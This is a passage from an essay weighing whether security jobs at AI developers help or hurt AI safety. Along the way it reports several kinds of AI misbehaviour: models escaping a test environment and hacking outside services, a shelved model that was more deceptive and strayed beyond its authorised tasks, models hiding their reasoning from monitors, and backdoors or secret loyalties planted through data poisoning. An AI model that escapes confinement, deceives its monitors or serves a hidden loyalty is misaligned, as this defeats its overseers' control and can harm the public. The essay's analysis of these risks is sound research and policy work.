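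Someone else in the discussion suggested that rivals could let each other query their models without handing over the weights. Habryka agreed that this would bring much of the benefit if each side could be sure the other was offering its strongest model and hadn't weakened it. He suspected this would be hard to prove without leaking information. Some security engineers are working on closely related problems, as in the Anthropic project on proving which model is running without revealing it.

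Another participant thought that ordinary spying might provide enough verification by default. Securing model weights doesn't necessarily prevent such spying. A cap on outgoing traffic can stop a thief from copying terabytes of weights, but a spy can report in a few words that a new model exists and is twice as good as the last one. Habryka's worry therefore applies less to an engineer who protects the weights than to one who stops staff from talking about the models.

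The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues can't show how theft itself would affect a race. They treat espionage so effective that nobody can keep a secret as a case in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities, but in their model that knowledge doesn't make the spying country any more capable. They leave the decision to spy to future research. They also mention an estimate that Soviet spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, so in that case spying increased capability as well as knowledge.

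### A lockdown that comes too late

One participant in the 2024 discussion thought the debate should be about "when will you have extreme security" rather than "security or no security". In their scenario, a company with weak defences builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, because the commercial incentive outweighs the risk of theft. China steals the model immediately. The American government then secures the company so that China can't steal the next model. The government races ahead because China's research is now much faster too.

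*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, has a similar turning point. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarises it, a foreign power obtains the weights of a model called Agent-2, and the result is a sprint to copy and enlarge the system rather than invent new safeguards. Neither story is evidence that this will happen, but the race model shows why the order of events would matter. The theft makes the lead small and the lockdown then makes losing worse, so together they do more damage than either would alone. This is the third case in the table of invented leads, where the leader can maintain a safety level of only 25%.

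Habryka doubted that developers would manage to protect weights from a determined state, even though many people would want them to. He thought it would be an unprecedented achievement. If he is right, developers will never reach the extreme in Jordan's argument where nobody can steal anything, but they won't get a secure lead over other states either.

The scenario gives applicants a reason to start early. Strong security takes years to build, and helping to finish it before the first model that greatly speeds up research may prevent this kind of race. Someone who joins during the lockdown afterwards makes the next model harder to steal, but by then the rival has already caught up. Their work may still keep that model from criminals, though it is more likely to make the race worse.

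### What a pause agreement would need

If two rivals agreed to stop, each would have to trust that the other had stopped. The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, has proposed such an agreement, called Plan A. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters.

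Weight security matters to a plan like this because inspectors can't freeze a copy they don't know about. If a thief takes the paused model to a third country, development can continue there while the two signatories wait. But inspection can weaken security. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because proving compliance can require a country to reveal so much that it becomes vulnerable. Security engineers could ease this conflict by building systems that let an inspector check what a cluster is doing without being able to copy the model.

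Of these models, Gan's model of such an agreement comes closest to including theft. A follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer and has less left to learn. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely, and the leader can safely pause for that long.

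When Gan halves the rate of diffusion, to represent better protection of research techniques, the longest safe pause grows from 12 months to 15.2. The risk of a global catastrophe falls from 29% to 25% if the leader still pauses for 12 months, and to 18% if it pauses for the full 15.2. More than half of the benefit comes from the longer pause. The percentages are illustrative, since Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario and doesn't present them as estimates. Diffusion covers much more than stolen weights, so the result applies most directly to staff who protect research techniques.

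A pause also gets harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing while research stops, so a country that begins to cheat later can catch up sooner. At the start of the pause Gan models, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up, but after two years it needs only 5.7. The other side therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and eventually adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens after about 19 months in Gan's main example, or almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and the agreement then never starts unless monitoring is cheaper.

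Rivals might also hold back without a treaty. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low. When it is high, they can agree to keep pace with safety knowledge, and permanent racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

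Restraint is harder to sustain if the companies can hide new models before releasing them, because a company that breaks the understanding can build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for intermediate risks, restraint lasts only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. They conclude that companies need to be open about what their internal models can do. A company could tell the public that it has a dangerous model and still protect the weights, though the announcement might attract thieves.

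### Do leaders spend their lead on caution?

The case for a secure lead depends on what the leader does with the time it gains. Several events in 2026 suggest that people at leading developers want to slow down. In July, many of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report more than 1,300 signatories by late September. That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

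In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* made a more specific proposal. Among other measures, the law it outlined would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In Levin's example, X would have to wait twice, so it would finish in 12 to 14 months instead of eight. If nobody has stolen its model, X would still beat a fast rival, which needs 22 months. After a theft, the rival might need only 10, and X would be tempted to ask for an exemption.

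These proposals show that the leaders would like more time, but not that they would use a lead to slow down. Anthropic could wait 60 days on its own if it were confident of staying ahead, but Amodei is asking for a law that would make Anthropic's competitors wait too. Securing model weights does little to reduce competitive pressure between American companies, because the closest competitors have their own researchers and data centres and don't need to steal weights.

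Anthropic's eight-week delay of Mythos is at least one example of a developer using a lead for caution. But Anthropic delayed only the release and could have kept working on Mythos's successor meanwhile. Amodei's proposed wait would apply to that internal work.

A wait that binds only one country could also backfire. Gan tested a similar rule, in which the leader's researchers may use only a model from some months earlier. The rule reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% when considering the leader alone, but raised the global chance from 80% to 87% when a foreign follower was racing. This was because the leader lost time late in development and the follower caught up when both had very capable systems. Slower diffusion would give the leader more time for such a wait. If the United States adopted Amodei's proposal and China did not, protecting American models and techniques from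 theft would probably become more valuable.

An applicant's trust in the employer would also matter less, since the law would require even a reckless company to wait. Without such a law, the company decides how to use the time gained from better security. Before joining, an applicant can ask whether the company has ever delayed training, rather than just a release, while it was ahead. A company that never has will probably use the extra months to build its next model sooner. The job might still be worthwhile for preventing the harm a thief could do, but the applicant should not also count on it to gain time for safety.

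## Does better security let a company build what it would otherwise hold back?

Some developers have voluntarily promised, in their frontier safety frameworks, that once a model passes a certain level of ability, they will continue training or release it only with a certain level of security. A security engineer who provides that security removes the company's reason to stop. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might therefore do better to leave the job unfilled.

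The answer depends on what the company would do if the security weren't ready. If it always kept its promise to wait for the required protection, the engineer could only change the date on which a model arrives. The model would arrive on the same date if the company never kept that promise, and the engineer would only make it harder to steal.

Let *w* be the probability that the company would really wait, *B* the value of the theft that the engineer prevents if it wouldn't, and *D* the harm from the model arriving earlier if it would. The job is then worth roughly

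(1 − *w*) × *B* − *w* × *D*.

In the invented example above, preventing theft was worth 0.5 units. If the earlier arrival would do 0.25 units of harm, the job does more good than harm as long as *w* is below two-thirds. The job is worth +0.35 units if *w* is 0.2 and −0.175 units if *w* is 0.9.

The formula slightly understates the value of the engineer's work. If the company's promise covers only release, the finished weights sit on its servers during the wait, where a thief can still take them. Better security reduces that risk even if the company keeps its promise.

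### What the frameworks say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment covering training and release. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the new approach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two grades. "High" abilities make existing dangers significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, while "Critical" abilities create a new kind of danger.

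| Policy | Operative words on security | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep risk acceptable | Training and release of models that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation to the whole industry | Nothing, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or its close competitors all have strong safeguards |
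| OpenAI, 2025, High | "Require security controls meeting High standard" | Not stated, but the controls apply during development |
| OpenAI, 2025, Critical | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate controls | All further development |

Anthropic made the largest change. It still promises to maintain the protections it already has, but says of the more ambitious ones, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old promise was conditional too, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent ones. The new policy changes the default from strong safeguards with exceptions to weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will add to if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

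OpenAI's rule for Critical abilities looks stricter, but taken literally, "until we have specified" would let the company resume development once it had written down a standard. Other passages require the safeguards themselves during development, so OpenAI presumably meant that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical abilities. OpenAI's 2023 trial version had ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed above "high" after safeguards.

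The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind has its own framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists plans to halt development among their shared features, but stresses that each policy is unique. An applicant should check whether the developer's policy requires a level of security or only recommends it, and whether that level applies to training or only to release.

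### When the security wasn't ready

Anthropic had to meet its own condition in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. It activated protections it called ASL-3, which is a different standard from RAND's SL3. In the same month it narrowed the security part of its standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the attackers it covered, and the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

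Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that some colleagues thought the security standard was meant to prevent theft even by technical staff with authorised access to the weights. He considered this unrealistic in the time available, so the hardest part of the standard, as those colleagues understood it, did not delay anything. The policy led to a larger security effort and to limits on outgoing traffic, but Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard without those limits. If he is right, the engineers who built the limits made theft harder but did not remove any obstacle to release.

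The next condition was protection against states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He led the rewrite of the policy, and Anthropic dropped the condition before declaring that any model had triggered it. He did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Williams and Freund had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

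So *w* for security against states was probably close to zero at Anthropic even before the rewrite. An engineer there who works towards SL4 is mostly protecting models that the company would have built anyway.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could replace all its researchers or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, which would probably take something like SL4. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. A security engineer's work could shorten the delay in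 either situation. When Anthropic is ahead, though, preventing theft also helps preserve the lead that the promise depends on.

The best evidence for the objection comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the July hacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, which included stronger protection for the weights.

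OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the results eleven days later. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever succeeds. Many Astra workloads had yet to move to environments that met the new standard. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* included a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI had stopped the work because it lacked the necessary security, and could restart once engineers had supplied it.

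OpenAI decided workload by workload whether development of Astra could continue, allowing whatever met the new controls, although a strict reading of its framework might have required it to halt all development. In its defence, OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had Critical ability, and it was setting stricter controls as it went.

If such a restart took 200 engineers 14 days and the work divided evenly, one more engineer would have ended the pause about an hour and forty minutes sooner. The benefit would have been a better-built enclosure, when training resumed, for a model that might be able to attack well-defended systems.

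OpenAI's two-week wait is also weak evidence that it would wait two years. Together, these cases suggest that companies will pause for security they can put in place within weeks, especially after a public embarrassment, but will rewrite a condition that would take years to meet. If so, the delays that security staff can shorten are mostly brief, because companies were unlikely to accept long ones anyway.

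### What security costs in research time

Security can slow a company down as well as let it proceed. OpenAI wrote that its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. With a fixed supply of 100 chips, about 83 could run the models and the other 17 would be needed for monitoring. The slowdown also includes the weeks of rebuilding and the time researchers lose to restrictions.

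There are only rough guesses about what protection against the most capable states would require. *What AI companies should do*, a list of proposals for responsible developers, recommends preparing so that a company could switch to "extreme security" within about three months. Its example of a reasonable upper limit, which is not a forecast, is $10 billion to set up, $10 billion a year to run, and a 75% slowdown in research. With that slowdown, X in Levin's example would need 32 months instead of eight, which is long enough to lose to a fast rival that had stolen nothing.

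Anthropic's advertised experiment with a mock isolated research environment is meant to measure this loss, so the company probably doesn't have a reliable figure either. An engineer who persuades a developer to adopt such isolation slows its research. But much of the skill in the job is making strong security convenient, which recovers some of the lost speed.

The delay affects safety research too. People who study a model's inner workings, or test whether it deceives its users, need broad access to the newest models, so strict isolation might slow them more than it slows the people training the next one. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to its new environments first. A company that moved its commercial work first would leave less time for safety work, which is the opposite of what some people hope security will do.

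*What AI companies should do* also doubts that promising to wait for security is enough. Extreme security probably requires physical changes to data centres, and a company that starts too late must either proceed unsafely or pause while less scrupulous rivals continue. The proposals therefore favour starting the slow physical work now, before anyone knows exactly when it will be needed. An engineer who does this work early might remove a future reason to pause, but the evidence from Anthropic suggests that the company would be more likely to proceed without the security than to pause.

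### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model because of problems that better security would not have fixed. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* attributed the decision to safety concerns. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

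A release that depends on several conditions can't happen until the last one is met. GPT-6.1 Astra would still have failed its alignment tests if the security team had finished a month early. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold in August partly because the company wanted more evidence of alignment. So *w* should be the probability both that the company would wait and that security is the last condition to be met, which makes it smaller than an estimate based on the frameworks alone.

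OpenAI gave up less with this decision than it would have with a long pause. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Shelving a release also doesn't show that the company would stop training a model or using it internally.

Security could still make a company more willing to build a model it doesn't fully trust. OpenAI describes monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another, and a manager who is very confident in containment might accept a less trustworthy model. This risk comes mainly from the work of engineers who contain models, since preventing outsiders from stealing the weights gives a manager little reason to trust the model's behaviour.

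### Who can say no?

An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI generally can't stop a release by withholding a signature. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Security staff supply much of the evidence for these decisions. Their role may grow, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

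Some staff can interrupt work directly. At OpenAI, the most serious monitoring alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A cautious person on duty could stop an activity that a more compliant colleague would have let continue.

The worst result comes from certifying a system that doesn't meet the standard, because the company then proceeds with the model without the protection. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's old policy to declare that dangerous abilities were absent or that safeguards were on track, since the alternative might have been a ruinous pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. The new policy makes it easier to answer honestly, but it also gives a refusal to certify less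 force, because a pause no longer has to follow.

The effect of refusing to sign depends on whether someone else would. If a manager can find a willing colleague by the next morning, the engineer's refusal delays the work by only a day. A formal complaint may achieve more. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, promises to investigate them and to protect the people who make them, and updates its board on them every quarter. OpenAI also lets any employee report a suspected violation. But these reports are about breaches of the company's own policy, so staff have less to report each time a company drops a condition from it.

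Someone who wants AI development to slow down may be tempted to reject a system that meets the security requirements. Colleagues can check the system themselves, and if they found that one refusal was dishonest, they would have good reason to ignore that person's later refusals, even honest ones.

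## Does security entrench a few companies and governments?

Strong security could concentrate power in three ways. A developer whose work doesn't leak can stay ahead of its competitors for longer. Security is also expensive, which favours rich companies and gives governments a reason to help, usually with conditions. And secrecy means fewer people can see what the strongest models do, and for whom. This should trouble anyone who takes a security job at a company they distrust, because they may be making that company harder to challenge.

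### Keeping a lead from leaking away

AI developers learn a lot from each other without stealing anything, because researchers change jobs, read papers and study rival products. If knowledge spreads at the rate Gan assumes, a follower would close about three-quarters of the gap in a year in which the leader made no progress. If better protection of techniques halved that rate, the follower would close only about half the gap.

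Security staff who protect techniques do more to entrench a company than those who protect weights. Close competitors don't need the weights, but an engineer who stops Anthropic's researchers from discussing their methods slows honest competitors as well as spies. For now, open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models that companies release, which limits what anyone can gain from a lead.

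That could change once a developer automates its own research and each model speeds up work on the next. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, worry that the leading developer could then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. To prevent this, they suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and perhaps to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

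A rule like this would spread power more safely than theft does, because regulators would know who had the weights and could set conditions. But each buyer would have to guard its copy, and the first LLaMA model and Mistral's model both leaked from outside recipients. Sharing on this scale would need a lot of security engineers.

### Who can afford the protection?

Much of the cost of defending against attacks by a state depends little on how many customers a company serves. Suppose isolated data centres and the people to run them cost $5 billion a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend a tenth of it on security, while a company with $5 billion would have nothing left for anything else. If a government required SL5 from everyone who trained a leading model, the smaller company would have to stop training such models, merge or ask for help.

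The larger company would probably want help too, since RAND expects SL5 to require help from national security agencies. A government that provides it may ask for inspections, early access to models or a say in who works on them. Many key engineers at American developers are not US citizens, as Thiergart noted, so requiring them to have security clearances would give officials control over staffing decisions that companies now make themselves.

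Davidson and Hadshar see ways to get strong security with less central control. The government could provide or require strong security at several companies, or research could make it cheap enough for all of them. They call research into better security "robustly good" whether the West has one leading project or several. The career advisers make nearly the same claim, but about guarding a particular company. An engineer who publishes a cheap way to isolate model weights helps small developers as well, while one who builds it privately for the richest company adds to that company's advantage.

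### One Western project or several?

Some plans for governing AI would centralize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person. They would merge the leading Western developers into one project, or shut down all but the leader. Davidson and Hadshar think it very unclear whether this would be good, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

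One attraction of a single project is security, because it would have fewer systems to protect, more money and closer contact with the government's own experts. If a hostile state had a 20% chance of stealing the weights from each of three companies, and its attempts were independent, it would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one set. A single project would then be safer even if the state had a 40% chance of stealing its weights. One reader of the Forethought analysis similarly argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest.

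But a single project would also be a more tempting target. Its creation might prompt China to attack harder and sooner, before the new defences were ready. If it employed more people than the separate companies had between them, spies would have more staff to bribe. Davidson and Hadshar can't tell which of these effects would be larger, but they expect centralisation to stop weaker thieves more reliably than it would stop China, which has the skill to overcome better defences and would have a stronger motive to try.

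Davidson and Hadshar argue against a single project because it would end competition between companies. Rival companies employ experts who can recognise each other's misconduct and have a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to keep their customers, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project could promise to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and could accept limits on lobbying and advertising, but it would lose no customers to a rival if it broke those promises. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan with checks that seemed strong enough.

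People who worry more about losing control of AI may answer differently. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. One reader replied that centralisation would greatly slow progress. Another argued that it hardly matters who runs the project if nobody can control what it builds.

Security staff at private companies influence this debate more than they might expect. Davidson and Hadshar accept that they could be wrong if adequate security requires a centralised project. Engineers who show that several companies can each protect their models weaken one of the best arguments for merging those companies. If they fail, and a state steals an important model, a government might well conclude that it can protect only one project.

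### The Fable order

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take control of access to a private company's models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos with more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

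According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it considered narrow. It said other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

Some people suspected another motive for the June order. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

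The government soon relented, first letting Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Fable was available worldwide again. It also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to address the government's concerns.

Weight security helped make the order enforceable, though weak security didn't cause it, since nobody had stolen anything. Customers had no copies of the weights, so officials could cut off hundreds of millions of people by writing to one company. They could not have recalled an open-weight model this way. For several days in late June, officials in effect decided which organisations could use one of the world's strongest models.

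A power like this is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous, but alarming if officials use it to punish a company for refusing them something. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Congress has been slow to write binding rules. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. An engineer who joins a developer today can't know how a future administration will use the control that good security makes possible.

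### When the danger is inside the company

Anyone planning a coup has always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, who might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle. A head of government could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every test and later seize the capital. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The paper recommends strong security, both to prevent secret loyalties and to keep people away from versions of a model that have no safeguards.

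Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that secret loyalties vary in sophistication. In the simplest case, a fixed phrase triggers a fixed action. In the most worrying case, the model uses its own judgment about when and how to help whoever it secretly serves.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider states most likely to attempt such an attack and insiders moderately likely. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of very different sizes. An insider could do more by poisoning the smaller, private datasets that developers use late in training. In another study they cite, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

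Banerjee and Aarne thought that models still lacked the intelligence and awareness needed to scheme for someone else, though they expected this to change soon. It may be changing already. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November, people familiar with the companies' strongest internal models described systems that hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. A secretly loyal model would need to hide its reasoning, though hiding reasoning doesn't by itself show secret loyalty.

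#### Controls that bind executives

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among possible insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review their conduct. A company with excellent defences against foreign spies can therefore have almost none against its own chief executive.

Suppose, hypothetically, that outsiders have a 4% chance of planting a secret loyalty in a model and executives have a 2% chance, for a total of roughly 6%. Security staff halve the outsiders' chance, but they also make the company so secretive that colleagues are less likely to notice what an executive is doing. That raises the executives' chance to 5% and the total to 7%. If the staff instead build controls that apply to everyone and halve both chances, the total falls to 3%.

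Often the same tool can do either job, depending on who controls it.

| Control | Use against an outsider | What it needs to bind an executive |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Record what an intruder did | The board or an auditor holds a copy that no executive can edit |
| Digital signatures on weights | Reveal that someone has swapped the model | Several people must sign, and no executive can replace them alone |
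| Records of training data | Help investigators trace poisoned examples | Staff record executives' requests too |
| Approval before changes to a model | Makes one stolen login insufficient | Executives need the same approval as everyone else |

An executive who can dismiss the people holding the signing keys may be able to bypass these measures without breaking the system. The key holders need a board that understands what they are telling it and will back them.

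Even so, Banerjee calls the problem "very tractable" in *Secretly Loyal AIs* and thinks the main task is to make people aware of the defences and get companies to adopt them. Money may be a larger obstacle than that suggests, since Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will pay for the research and engineering. It must be especially hard to persuade executives to fund controls on themselves, so a recruit who does so probably adds more than one who improves a defence the company already wanted.

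#### Letting auditors in

Security can also keep out people who might find a secret loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data. A team that could only query the model, which is how most outside auditors work, did not find the goal.

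A company has good reason not to send its weights to every auditor, because each additional copy could be stolen. But it could let auditors examine the weights on its own machines, through the kind of restricted software that RAND recommends for researchers. Whether outsiders can inspect the model therefore depends partly on how a security engineer designs the system. If the engineer doesn't provide for auditors, managers can later refuse them access and truthfully say that the system doesn't allow it.

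### Models that the public never sees

Exclusive access becomes a more immediate concern if developers keep their best models for themselves. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some see this as a solution, since the companies could still sell products for science, mathematics and business. Others want to stop training new models.

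These models are much stronger than the ones on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If a company can do that with a model nobody else has, it might also gain an advantage in finance, lobbying or hacking, and outsiders could have trouble noticing.

Weight security makes this secrecy more practical, because an internal-only policy works only if the model stays inside the company. Security doesn't cause the secrecy, though. By Mills's account, the companies are holding models back because they struggle to control them, and a company that sells access online keeps its weights private anyway. An internal-only policy also keeps customers, competitors and independent researchers from testing the model.

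An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The company had also delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security. That suggests it takes the danger seriously, but outsiders can't learn from it who uses the company's internal models or for what.

SB 53, a California law from September 2025, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, according to Plural Policy's digest of the bill. A California Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the late amendments, which also removed the assessments from the part of the law that requires publication. The law therefore lets a few officials, but not voters, learn about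 these risks.

Some of this secrecy isn't needed to protect weights. A developer could publish how many employees use its strongest internal model, which departments they work in, and whether anyone may use it without monitoring. A thief would learn little that is useful from this. Security staff are well placed to point this out because they can tell information that helps an attacker from information that only embarrasses the company.

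### What employees may see and say

Developers have good reasons to keep their staff quiet. An employee can reveal a valuable technique in a conversation, and a careless remark about an unrepaired software flaw could help a criminal exploit it. News of a powerful internal model might also attract thieves. Many organisations with secrets therefore apply a need-to-know rule, which gives each employee only the information their job requires. If a company divides a project among ten teams, a spy in one team can steal only part of it.

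A potential whistleblower in that team also sees only part of the work. An engineer might prepare training data for a "customer preferences" project without learning that the customer is the chief executive. Need-to-know rules are safer when people outside the management chain, such as independent auditors, can see all of the work.

Insider-threat staff face a similar problem. They look for employees who search through unfamiliar files, download a lot or send documents outside the company. Linwei Ding did this when he stole Google's designs, but someone collecting evidence for a regulator might leave the same traces, so an investigator needs to find out why the person took the files. If the investigator reports to the executive whom the employee was about to accuse, the investigation could silence the employee.

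#### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Companies can also use money to keep employees quiet. OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

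A promise never to criticise an employer does nothing to protect model weights. A company can forbid former staff to reveal its source code and still let them say that its managers are reckless. An applicant can therefore support strict rules on technical secrets without accepting a non-disparagement agreement.

#### What the law now protects

SB 53 deals with part of the problem. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain "covered" employees from reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The danger has to come from a "catastrophic risk", as the law defines it, but needn't involve a breach of the law.

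LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that "covered employees" might include anyone responsible for information security, since the law counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. A court could read the term more narrowly. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report a breach of the law, and a large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework.

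The definition of catastrophic risk has a serious gap for someone worried about power grabs. It covers AI that provides expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. LawAI points out that it omits a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit, at any scale. An engineer who learns that an executive plans to use a model this way would have to show reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken a law, however dangerous the plan is.

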